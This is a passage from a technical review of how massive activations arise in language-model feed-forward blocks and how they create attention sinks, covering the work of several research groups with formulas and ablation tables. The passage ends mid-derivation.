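This explains several regularities in massive activations. They occur in only a few channels because only a few channels have such a large eigenvalue. Those channels rise together because their matrices have almost the same eigenvector $s$. If two channels share $s$ and have eigenvalues 0.6 and 0.3, the first channel's activation is twice the second's for every token, because $d\cos^2\theta$ is the same for both. Few tokens are affected because few vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space lie close to $s$.

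Sun and colleagues checked this against the weights by computing the size of $U_k$ for every channel in every feed-forward block of Llama 2 7B. $U_k$ was exceptionally large only for the channels with massive activations, and only in step-up and step-down blocks. In Llama 3 8B, the same calculation gives exceptionally large values for channels 788, 1384 and 4062, which are also the channels that spike.

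The weights also show why a single eigenvector dominates. For the neurons that matter, $g_i$ and $u_i$ are nearly parallel. If $g_i=a\,s$ and $u_i=b\,s$, neuron $i$ contributes $w_{ki}\,ab\,(s\cdot h)^2$ to channel $k$, which is already in the final form with $\lambda=w_{ki}\,ab$. A few unusually large entries $w_{ki}$ then determine which channels receive the result. (This design makes the amplification efficient but isn't essential, since models that Sun and colleagues trained without it also developed large values, more gradually.)

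### Why the first token triggers it

An amplifier of this kind needs an input that points along $s$. For the first token, position matters far more than meaning. Sun and colleagues placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations. The share was at least 98.4% in all seven models they tested, and the same tokens rarely developed massive activations at later positions.

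The first token has only itself to attend to, so its attention weight is exactly 1 in every head. Softmax has no further effect, and the attention block reduces to one fixed matrix applied to the token's normalised vector:

$$\text{output}=\Big(\sum_{\text{heads}}W_O W_V\Big)h.$$

Sun and colleagues propose that the matrix, which is the same for every prompt, turns the first token's vector towards $s$, and that the step-up block then produces the massive activation. The few exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings have stayed close to their random starting values. This suggests that position alone isn't quite enough, and that an embedding needs some training before the fixed matrix can turn it towards $s$.

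Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested whether the first position itself matters or only the lack of earlier tokens. They changed Llama 2 7B's attention so that the token at index 10 could attend only to itself, while later tokens attended as usual. The token at index 10 immediately became an attention sink, as it did in Llama 3 8B. They measured how much attention the token received, not the size of its activations, but the result is good evidence that being cut off from earlier tokens matters more than being first.

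Li and colleagues explain the effect by averaging. The first token receives only its own value vector, while every later token receives a weighted average of the value vectors of several tokens. Averages vary less than single values. With equal weights over $n$ unrelated tokens, the variance falls to $1/n$ of the original. In layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the first token's attention output varied far more from one random text to the next than the output at any later position, and the attention block's output matrix preserved this difference.

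A second experiment supports this account. Li and colleagues took the attention output $o$ of an ordinary token and moved it away from the average output $\mu$:

$$o'=\mu+c\,(o-\mu).$$

As $c$ increased, the token drew more attention. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor, without first subtracting the average, lengthened the vector but had no such effect. The effect therefore depends on how far the output is from the average. The same reasoning may explain why long runs of one repeated token also produce massive activations, since averaging identical vectors doesn't reduce their variance.

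Li and colleagues then traced the first token through the feed-forward block of layer 2 and found what they call a super neuron, number 7890, with exceptionally large gate and up weights. It activates strongly on the first token and hardly at all on other tokens. Most of its output weights are close to zero, but the few large ones include the weight to channel 2533, one of the two channels where Llama 2 7B has massive activations.

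Variance can't be the whole explanation. High variance means different first tokens produce different attention outputs, but the amplifier only works if nearly all of those outputs point in the same direction. Li and colleagues show that first tokens activate neuron 7890, but they don't explain why almost any first token does.

### Why some full stops and line breaks trigger it too

A full stop in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, so its attention block need not act as a fixed matrix, as it does at the first position. Sun and colleagues argue that it still behaves much like one because early attention heads give the full stop a high score with itself. The score is high because of the gains in RMSNorm, which make a vector come out longer if its large channels are the ones with large gains. The embeddings of full stops and line breaks match the gains unusually well, so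 their normalised vectors are long and many heads give most of their weight to the token itself. The token's attention output is then close to what it would have been at the first position.

This account is also incomplete because it doesn't explain why, in LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break has massive activations. A later one has the same embedding and should match the gains equally well. Wang also reports that first tokens and later tokens reach their large size through different computational pathways. The two findings are compatible if the pathways differ in the early attention blocks and then meet at the amplifier, but they are a reason not to treat a full stop as simply another first token.

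### One layer

Shi and colleagues (2026) attribute the massive activations to a single layer, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer, or ME layer. It is layer 7 in their main example, Qwen3-4B. In earlier layers, the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block outputs a vector of about the same length for the first token as for other tokens. In layer 7, the RMSNorm's output for the first token is much longer. Only the RMSNorm's gains can cause this difference, and the extra length is concentrated in the channels with the largest gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies this output.

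To separate the two effects, Shi and colleagues removed each component from layer 7 in turn:

- Without the RMSNorm, the first token still had massive activations, but much smaller ones.
- Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared on the first token in the middle layers, then faded in deeper ones.

They conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains massive activations, while the RMSNorm sets their scale. This fits the quadratic formula well, because the output grows with the square of the input vector's length. But the second result suggests that one layer doesn't explain everything, since some other part of the network can evidently produce large values, at least for a while.

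The ME layer is often the one that contains a step-up block. Shi and colleagues place it at layer 7 in Qwen3 8B, which contains step-up block 14, and at layer 4 in Qwen2.5 7B, which contains step-up block 8. Qwen2.5 7B has a second step-up block in layer 5, so attributing the massive activations to a single layer is a simplification for that model.

Shi and colleagues report that the ME layer in Llama 3.1 8B is layer 6, while Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report layer 2 for a DeepSeek model built on it. Further training might have changed the layer, but the difference more likely comes from how each group identifies it. Mao and colleagues look for a feed-forward output that contains a value above 100, while Shi and colleagues look for a sharp jump in the length of the token's vector. Shi and colleagues also note that this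 length keeps growing after the ME layer in Llama 3.1.

### One channel

Mao and colleagues argue that a single channel in the input to the amplifying block controls the amplification. They ran short sequences of random tokens through Llama 3.2 1B. At the input to the feed-forward block of layer 2, channel 894 was about 8.8 on the first token, and every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. In one sequence, channel 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0 on the four later tokens. They named this channel the massive activation gating channel.

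They then fed the block vectors of random values. The output had massive activations when they swapped the largest value into channel 894, but not when they swapped it into channel 0 or channel 1742. The block therefore responds to a large value in channel 894 even when the rest of the vector is random.

Their theorem describes what happens as one channel's value $x$ grows while the others stay fixed. A neuron whose gate weight for that channel is positive opens, and its SiLU approaches the identity. A neuron with a negative gate weight closes. The output approaches

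$$x^2\sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j,$$

where $\omega_j$ is the direction in which neuron $j$ writes to the stream, and $\alpha_j$ is the product of its gate weight, its up weight and the length of its column in $W_{\text{down}}$, or zero if the gate weight isn't positive. In Llama 3.2 1B, neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared $\alpha_j$. Its output weights are concentrated on the few channels with massive activations. In other models, two or three neurons share this role.

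The table gives the gating channel in each of the six models studied. Its last two columns compare the gate vector before and after SiLU. Both values would be 1 if SiLU had no effect.

| Model | Layer | Gating channel | Value that triggers it | Main neurons | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310 | High | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 2 | 717 | High | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
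| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 894 | High | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 | 2 | Low | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | Low | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 1395 | Low | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues reject the explanation by Sun and colleagues because they conclude that its near-identity assumption holds only for Llama 2 7B. Their figures show that the assumption fails badly in the two Qwen-based models, but Sun and colleagues had derived it for Llama 2 7B alone and wrote that other models differ in the details.

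The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the quadratic formula only requires SiLU to preserve the few neurons that write the massive activations, not the whole gate vector. The theorem also ends in a quadratic, with the closed neurons left out. The simpler formula squares the cosine, so it gives the same output for $h$ and $-h$, and the theorem corrects this flaw. In a real block, reversing the input closes the gates that were open, which is why a gating channel triggers massive activations in only one direction.

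One of the two neurons that Mao and colleagues identified in Llama 2 7B, neuron 7890, is the super neuron that Li and colleagues found by a different method. Together, the results describe a path from channel 310 through neuron 7890 to channel 2533.

Another experiment raises doubts about whether one channel controls the outcome in real text. Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 on the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured how much of the next layer's attention went to that token. The share was 0.89 at the channel's normal value of 8.81 and stayed near that for every replacement down to −2.5. They report that the massive activations remained over this range too. The share fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below, and at −25 the massive activations were gone.

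Setting this channel to zero, an ordinary value for a later token, was not enough to make the first token behave like an ordinary one. The first token's other channels must therefore normally be enough to trigger the amplifier, although a strongly negative value in this channel can shut it off. The name "gating channel" is fair if it means the strongest single influence rather than the only one. Mao and colleagues do not explain why training gives this role to one channel and not another.

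### One weight

If a few neurons write the massive activations, deleting a few of their output weights should remove the activations. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing one parameter out of billions raised a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduced its accuracy on tests to the level of guessing. Apple, where most of the researchers worked, says these "super weights" have corresponding "super activations".

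A super weight is an entry $w_{ki}$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects a strongly activated neuron to a channel with massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the weight from neuron 7890 to channel 2533 fits this description. Setting such a weight to zero can prevent a massive activation on every spike token in every text. This large change to the residual stream helps explain why deleting a single parameter can damage the model.

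Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Zeroing the weights Yu and colleagues had listed raised perplexity by orders of magnitude in all five models where they tried this. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, although accuracy on a set of school science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In five other models, zeroing weights they chose by size alone had no measurable effect.

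They take this as evidence that super weights are not universal. But the method of choosing the weights changed along with the models, so those five models may have super weights that a ranking by size misses. A large weight matters only if its neuron is strongly active, which can't be determined from the weight's size. The result does show that a large weight isn't necessarily important.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether the positions of the important weights depend on the text. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in the feed-forward blocks every time. The positions are therefore a fixed property of the trained model and depend little on the text.

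Super weights also seem poorly suited to storing new information. When Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on the science questions but let only its largest weights change, accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%. Most of the weights in the larger sets can't be super weights in the strict sense, but training only the 100 largest lowered accuracy just as much.

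## How do massive activations turn tokens into attention sinks, and what do the sinks do?

Attention heads read a copy of the residual stream rescaled by RMSNorm, in which all spike tokens have nearly the same vector. Heads can learn queries that match this vector, which turns the spike tokens into attention sinks. It is less clear what sinks do for the model.

### What normalisation does to a spike token

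Take a token with 4,096 channels that holds 2,000 in one channel, 1,000 in another and about 0.5 in each of the rest. Its vector is about 2,236 long. RMSNorm with gains of 1 rescales every vector to a length of $\sqrt{4096}$, or 64, so it multiplies each channel of this one by about 0.029:

| Channel | Spike token, before | Spike token, after | Ordinary token, before | Ordinary token, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
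| First spike channel | 2,000 | 57.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second spike channel | 1,000 | 28.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each of the other 4,094 | 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.5 | 1 |

The other 4,094 channels may hold a lot of information about the token, but that information reaches the attention heads at about one seventieth of its usual strength.

Suppose another spike token has 1,900 and 950 in the two spike channels and different values elsewhere. RMSNorm also scales its spikes to 57.2 and 28.6, because massive activations keep a nearly fixed ratio to one another and RMSNorm removes the overall size. Even if every other channel had the opposite sign, the cosine similarity of the two normalised vectors would be above 0.999. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 7B, where spike tokens differ before the step-up block and have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

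The same arithmetic explains why making a massive activation even larger achieves little. Values of 20,000 and 10,000 would still become 57.2 and 28.6. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay, its largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but its sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 33.8%. (Their sink ratio is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.)

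For a spike token, only two columns of a head's key matrix matter, so the key is approximately

$$k \approx 57.2\,w_1 + 28.6\,w_2,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the columns for the two spike channels. This key is nearly the same for every spike token in every text, apart from the rotation that encodes position, and the first token's position never changes. Sun and colleagues report that the keys of spike tokens usually span only one or two dimensions, although each head has 128 to work with.

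Because a sink's key is fixed, a head only has to learn queries that share a component in the key's direction to attend to the sink from any token. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and, for a given query, every token except the sink has an attention score of 0. If the sink's score is also 0, it receives 1% of the attention. With a score of 5 it receives 60%, and with a score of 8 it receives 97%.

The spike token's value vector is also nearly constant, because it depends on only two columns of the value matrix. Training can make the weighted sum of these columns small without much effect on what the head copies from ordinary tokens, whose activations in the spike channels are only about 1 each. The spike token therefore ends up with a strong key and a value vector near zero.

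Some heads have no sink, even in models with massive activations. Sun and colleagues argue that a head has a sink only when ordinary queries lie closer to the spike tokens' keys than to other keys. They illustrate this with plots of one head of each kind, and they tested it by training models with different head sizes. With 32 heads in each layer, the sink ratio rose from 4.1% when each head had 8 dimensions to 46.0% when each had 128. It also rose, from 11.0% to 52.1%, when they replaced 512 heads of 8 dimensions with 16 heads of 256, keeping the total width the same. Larger heads seem to have more room to separate the sink's key from the others.

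### Removing the massive activation

If massive activations cause sinks, preventing them should remove the sinks. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested this by discarding the feed-forward block's output for the first token at the layers where massive activations arise. The rest of the model ran as usual. In LLaMA3 8B, doing this in the first layer was enough:

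| Measure in LLaMA3 8B | Normal | Output discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention | 85–100% | 0% |
| Length of the first token's vector, relative to other tokens | 100 to 1,000 times | Less than 2 times |
| Entropy of the representations | 0.02 bits | 0.4–0.5 bits |

The last row refers to compression, which other researchers had already noticed in the middle layers of language models. To measure it, one stacks the vectors of all tokens into a matrix $X$ and finds its singular values $\sigma_j$, which give the strength of each independent direction. The entropy is

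$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2},$$

and it is close to zero when one direction accounts for nearly everything. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a massive activation forces this to happen. If $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the largest share $p_1$ is at least $M/(M+R)$. In a text of 100 tokens whose first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, that is 10,000/10,099, or 99%.

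The theorem is correct, but "compression" is a misleading name for the effect. The matrix includes the first token's vector, and this one long row lowers the entropy even if the other 99 rows are as varied as before. Classifiers trained on the hidden vectors were most accurate at 25–75% of the model's depth, roughly where the measured entropy is lowest. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret this accuracy as a benefit of compression. At the least, it means these layers still hold a lot of usable information.

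Their evidence on sinks also has exceptions. Massive activations develop in several steps in some models, so the researchers had to discard the output of two layers in Qwen2 7B and four in Pythia-410M. In some models, sinks persisted after the compression disappeared. Across six models, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector correlated strongly with changes in entropy (−0.9) but only moderately with changes in the number of sinks (0.58). Gemma 7B produces the same contrast in vector length by starting with long vectors and shortening all except the first.

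Discarding a block's whole output removes more than the massive activation, so Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tried limiting only the largest value in Pythia-410M. Lower limits generally weakened the sinks, though less regularly than they raised the entropy. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that in models that also process sound and video, zeroing a single dominant dimension removed most of the sink pattern, and removing the dominant dimensions lowered scores on two audio-visual tests.

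Timing is evidence against a simple rule that massive activations come first and sinks follow. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) recorded the first layer in which at least half the heads had a sink on the first token. In Qwen3, the massive activation appeared at layer 6 for all 50 prompts, while the sinks reached this threshold at layer 7 for 40 prompts and layer 3 for the other 10. The rule fits the 40 later sinks, but the 10 earlier ones must have had another cause. Some of those 10 may have been temporary, since sinks don't always last.

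Sinks form in another way in GPT-2. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced them to a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's effect on the position vector, and the structure of the key matrix. Models that lack any one of these still develop sinks. Sun and colleagues also trained models that had sinks but only small activations. Massive activations therefore cause sinks in many common models, but sinks can form without them.

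Studies disagree about whether GPT-OSS has an attention sink on the first token. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, report no such sink in models of its type, whose heads have a learned sink. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found sinks on the first token of GPT-OSS, mostly in the middle layers. They suggest that the learned sink can't fully replace the first token because it has no value vector, so it can't add anything to a head's output.

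### A way for a head to do nothing

Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head can't simply attend to nothing. A head with nothing useful to add can instead attend to a sink with a tiny value vector, which leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, called this a "no-op", the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

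In BERT-base, more than 97% of the extreme values in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11 were on separator markers, full stops or commas. One attention head examined in the model gave nearly all its weight to these same tokens, which had small value vectors, so its output was small. At other times, it moved part of its weight to ordinary tokens and made a partial update.

Their explanation of how this produces outliers has several steps:

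1. To leave a token unchanged, a head must put almost all its weight on tokens with small values.
2. This requires a large gap in scores, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.
3. Normalisation shrinks large inputs, so an earlier feed-forward block has to write a very large value to produce that gap.
4. The unwanted weights never quite reach zero, so training keeps pushing the value higher.

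If this is right, a head that can produce exact zeros shouldn't need outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tested the prediction with clipped softmax, which stretches the weights slightly and then cuts them off at 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big).$$

A negative $\gamma$ makes exact zeros possible, and a $\zeta$ above 1 makes exact ones possible. They trained BERT-base from scratch with different settings:

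| $\gamma$ | $\zeta$ | Largest activation | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (ordinary softmax) | 735 | 3,076 | 4.49 |
| 0 | 1.03 | 741 | 1,707 | 4.49 |
| −0.003 | 1 | 688 | 2,149 | 4.46 |
| −0.03 | 1 | 20 | 80 | 4.41 |

Allowing attention weights of exactly one made almost no difference to the largest activation. Allowing weights of exactly zero nearly eliminated the outliers, but only with the stronger setting, $\gamma=-0.03$, probably because of the length of the training texts. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.008. Clipping with $\gamma=-0.03$ turns all of these weights into zeros, so the head can do nothing without any large scores, while with $\gamma=-0.003$ they all stay above zero.

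This is good evidence that outliers in BERT arise because attention heads need a way to do nothing. That need probably doesn't explain every kind of outlier, because when Kaul and colleagues gave GPT-2 a softmax that allows a head to do nothing, the outliers on later tokens remained.

A sink can also turn a head down without switching it off. Fu and colleagues show this by separating the sink from the other tokens. If the sink's value is zero and its weight is $a_{\text{sink}}$, the head's output is

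$$o=(1-a_{\text{sink}})\sum_{j\ne\text{sink}}\tilde a_j v_j,$$

where the weights $\tilde a_j$ are what the other tokens would receive if the sink weren't there. A sink weight of 0.9 reduces the head's output to a tenth of its size without changing its direction. The factor $1-a_{\text{sink}}$ acts as a gate, and it depends on the text because the scores do.

Sun and colleagues tested this idea by giving each attention head an explicit gate. When the gate depended on the token's current vector, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 6.4% and perplexity stayed at 10.1. The ratio fell only to 41.3% when the gate had a fixed, learned setting, and to 41.1% when it depended only on position. Sinks therefore seem to substitute for a gate that responds to the context.

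### Active and dormant heads

Guo and colleagues studied when a head uses its sink by training a transformer with one layer and one head on a toy task. In this task, after any of three trigger tokens, the next token is a copy of the one before the trigger. The feed-forward block learned to predict the next token from the current one, and the head learned the copying. The head attended to the previous token on trigger tokens and to the first token, whose value vector had become very small, on all others. They call these two states "active" and "dormant".

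They also found a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia text. Such a head is useful for one type of text, and the sink keeps it from interfering when the model processes other types. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the strength of the sinks in the middle and late layers of Pythia-410M also varied from prompt to prompt.

The toy model also suggests how training creates the sink. When many tokens attend to the first one, a large value there would disturb all of them, so training shrinks it. Attending to the first token then disturbs the others less, so they attend to it more. Guo and colleagues proved that this feedback occurs in a simplified version of the task and observed the same shrinking value during the training of OLMo-7B.

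Some heads, however, appear dormant nearly all the time. Fu and colleagues averaged the gate factor over many tokens and found that a few heads in each model were consistently active while many others contributed little. They cite earlier experiments in which zeroing more than a quarter of the heads did not reduce accuracy. For the dormant heads, the sink may be more a sign that they never learned a useful function than a switch.

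### The sink as a key bias

A sink that only absorbs attention doesn't have to be a real token. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave every head an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this extra key, and the models performed about as well as before. Adding learned values without keys did not move the sink. Gu and colleagues conclude that the first token normally acts as a key bias, a fixed vector that each query can match and that stores surplus attention.

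This is the clearest evidence that the sink doesn't depend on the first token's text. It also explains why a near-constant key is so useful. The model has no separate key bias, so the key of a token that every position can attend to serves as one.

Using a real token as the attention sink may interfere with retrieval. Fu and colleagues plotted queries and keys from several models and found that ordinary queries cluster around the first token's key, while ordinary keys lie away from it. They argue that this leaves less room to distinguish between the other tokens, which would make it harder to retrieve the right one from a long text. In models with a separate sink or an explicit gate, the queries and keys were more spread out. These models differ in many ways, so the plots are only weak evidence for the argument.

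### Protection against mixing

A different explanation is that sinks prevent tokens from mixing too much across the whole stack of layers. Each attention block adds a blend of other tokens' information to every token, and after enough blending the tokens could become hard to tell apart. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues credit this argument to Barbero and colleagues (2025).

A made-up example shows how a sink could slow the mixing of information between tokens. Suppose two tokens hold 4 and 8 in some channel, and each layer moves both of them a quarter of the way towards each other. The gap halves at every layer, so it shrinks from 4 to 0.004 after ten layers. If a sink whose value vector is zero takes 90% of the attention, each token moves only a fortieth of the way per layer, and the gap after ten layers is still 2.4.

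Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use this idea in a theory with three phases. Roughly the first fifth of the layers mix tokens broadly, the middle layers mostly stop mixing once massive activations have created sinks, and the last 15% make selective changes. As evidence, they scored how evenly each token spreads its attention. The score is above 0.7 in the early layers and drops to between 0.3 and 0.4 when the sinks appear. But a head that focuses on one token scores low by definition, so the drop confirms that sinks exist but doesn't show that the model needs protection from mixing.

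Sun and colleagues favour a narrower version, in which sinks let a head ignore distant tokens. Heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens, and whatever attention they don't need goes to the first token instead of to distant text. To test this, Sun and colleagues changed which positions counted in training:

| Positions that counted in training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
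|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

They conclude that sinks arise mainly from predicting text with a short context. The first three rows also count slightly against the over-mixing account, since longer texts have more tokens to mix and might be expected to need more sinks.

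However, Sun and colleagues measured the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens. The models in the last two rows were never trained to make predictions that early in a text, so their low ratios might not hold for longer texts. These models' massive activations also grew to about ten times the usual size, which would be surprising if the models did not use sinks at all.

Yang and Song describe another account, by Ruscio and colleagues (2025), in which sink tokens are reference frames that anchor the space of representations. Softmax gives one way to make this concrete, because it depends only on differences between scores. The ratio of any token's weight to the sink's is $\exp(s_j - s_{\text{sink}})$, where $s_j$ and $s_{\text{sink}}$ are their scores, so the sink's score works as a common threshold. In this form the account makes much the same predictions as the key-bias account. Gu and colleagues'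 experiment also shows that a learned vector can take over the sink's role, so the reference point needn't be a token.

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of the same process. A constant key gives the head a default target, a tiny value vector means that attending to this target adds little to the head's output, and the text determines how much the head attends to it. If many heads do this in many layers, tokens mix less. But the no-op and gate accounts depend on the sink contributing almost nothing to the head's output, which isn't always true according to recent measurements.

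### When the update is not nil

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so a token with a high weight can still contribute little. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks in vision transformers that have negligible values from those that broadcast a shared update to many positions.

In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) measured each token's contribution to an attention block's output in Llama-3.1-8B by projecting the token's weighted value vector onto that output. This measure accounts for the token's attention weight and the value vector's length and direction. Attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contributions for later tokens, but only 8% for the first token.

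The first token's value vectors were short, as the no-op account predicts, but they also pointed in a consistent direction. Their cosine similarity to other tokens' value vectors averaged about −0.2, while the other tokens' value vectors had a similarity of about 0.2 to one another. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) independently reports slightly negative similarities and interprets the sink as a learned subtraction.

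Cunningham and Cirone then scaled the first token's value vectors towards zero in layers 2 to 30, and perplexity rose steadily as the values shrank. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, report that zeroing the first token's value causes negligible loss. Both results can be right if the rise is small. A steady rise is evidence that the value vector has a function, but not that the model depends heavily on it.

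The sink's proposed function is to cancel noise. An attention head puts small weights on many irrelevant tokens, and their contributions add up because their value vectors point partly in the same direction. The sink's value vector points slightly in the opposite direction, so adding it cancels part of this sum.

Here is an invented example. Let the other tokens' average value have length 1 and define the shared direction, and give the sink a value of length 0.4 with a cosine of −0.2 to it. A sink with a value of zero would leave only the contribution in the second column:

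| Sink's attention weight | Shared direction, zero value | Shared direction, opposed value | Total length, opposed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.40 |

At a weight of 0.9, the opposed value cancels most of what remains in the shared direction. But it also adds a component perpendicular to that direction, so the total output is longer than it would be if the value were zero. Cunningham and Cirone call sinks "information suppressors", which is accurate for the shared direction but not for the whole output.

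The total is shortest at a weight of about 0.8, not 1.0. Cunningham and Cirone found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and attribute it to the opposing directions. But their formula also gives a minimum below 1.0 when the sink's value is perpendicular to the others, so this pattern is weaker evidence for suppression than the cosine similarities. Their plots of one head are more direct evidence. When they set the sink's value to zero, the head's weak outputs all moved into the range of directions typical of ordinary values.

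Suppression is compatible with the idea of a gate, because the sink's weight still scales down the other tokens' contributions and the head then adds a small correction. But it rules out the strict version of the no-op account, in which a dormant head adds nothing.

How much the correction matters seems to depend on the model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines models that process both images and text, in which some image patches become sinks. In models whose layers can all attend to the whole input, these patches receive 29–77% of the attention within the image but contribute only 3–16% of the length of the attention output vector. Dropping them from Qwen3-VL-8B changed none of its answers on a visual test, so its accuracy stayed at 73%. Gemma-4 has some layers that attend only to a limited window and can't reach the sink in the text. Its image sinks have values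 of ordinary size, and the model depends on them, although the attention pattern looks the same.

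## Do outliers hold information about the text or a constant?

Researchers compare two ways of replacing an outlier's value, because deleting it doesn't reveal what it holds. Zero ablation sets the value to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, which keeps it large but removes any variation between inputs. If zero ablation breaks a model and mean ablation doesn't, the model depends on the value, but the value carries little information about the text.

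By this test, the outliers in language models are mostly constants. There is better evidence of content in some attention sinks, but it comes mainly from toy tasks and image models.

### Replacing massive activations with their average

In 2024 Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B in the layer where they first appear and let the remaining layers run as usual. Setting the values to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to a number too large for the computer to represent, and lowered average accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks from about 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead left perplexity at 5.47 and barely changed accuracy. The model evidently doesn't use small variations in these values, such as the difference between 1,900 and 2,000.

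Suppose a channel holds 2,000 on the first token of a text and roughly zero on the other 99. Its average over all 100 tokens is about 20, which matches none of their values, so the average has to cover only the tokens that have the massive activation. But replacing values with this average leaves the large values on the same tokens, so the test can't detect whether information is carried by which tokens have them. It rules out only that the exact size of the value matters.

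### The dominant channel

An outlier dimension is large on nearly every token, so mean ablation can remove all its variation, both within a text and between texts. (The average has to cover many texts. An average over one text would preserve anything that is constant within it, such as its language.)

The 1.3-billion-parameter model with one dominant channel, which lost so much when Nazari and colleagues deleted that channel, was one of eleven that they trained on 100 billion tokens each with the same recipe. The models differ only in how they move information between tokens. Two use softmax attention, and one of these also normalises its queries and keys. The other nine use forms of linear attention, which stores earlier tokens in a matrix $S$ of fixed size. In the simplest form, each token adds the product of its value and key, and a query reads the result:

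$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_tq_t.$$

Versions with decay first multiply the old matrix by factors of at most 1, so that earlier tokens fade.

The table gives perplexity for five of these models. Nazari and colleagues changed the channel only where the blocks read it, so they could delete it for the queries and keys but keep it for the values, or the reverse.

| Model | Intact | Deleted for queries and keys | Deleted for values | Deleted for all three | Replaced by its mean |
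|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 15.66 | 280.51 | 16.86 | 448.70 | 16.89 |
| Softmax attention, normalised queries and keys | 15.66 | 81.30 | 17.18 | 76.61 | 16.08 |
| Linear attention, no decay | 17.93 | 21.23 | 18.20 | 23.62 | 19.81 |
| Linear attention, one decay rate per head | 16.94 | 17.41 | 17.12 | 18.21 | 17.16 |
| Linear attention, one decay rate per channel | 15.86 | 16.64 | 15.98 | 18.81 | 16.26 |

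The rise to 449 applies only to ordinary softmax attention. Normalising the queries and keys cuts the damage to 77. The last model in the table predicts text almost as well as the softmax models but loses only about 3 points without its dominant channel, so a model can predict well without depending heavily on one channel. Nazari and colleagues suggest that decay already helps a model focus on some tokens and ignore others, which would make a large channel less necessary, but they didn't test this.

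A little algebra shows how a constant can matter so much to queries and keys. Suppose the channel holds $c$ on every token, and let $a$, $b$ and $w$ be the columns of the query, key and value matrices that read it. With primes for what the other channels contribute, the query of token $t$ is $ca+q'_t$ and the key of token $s$ is $cb+k'_s$. Their dot product is

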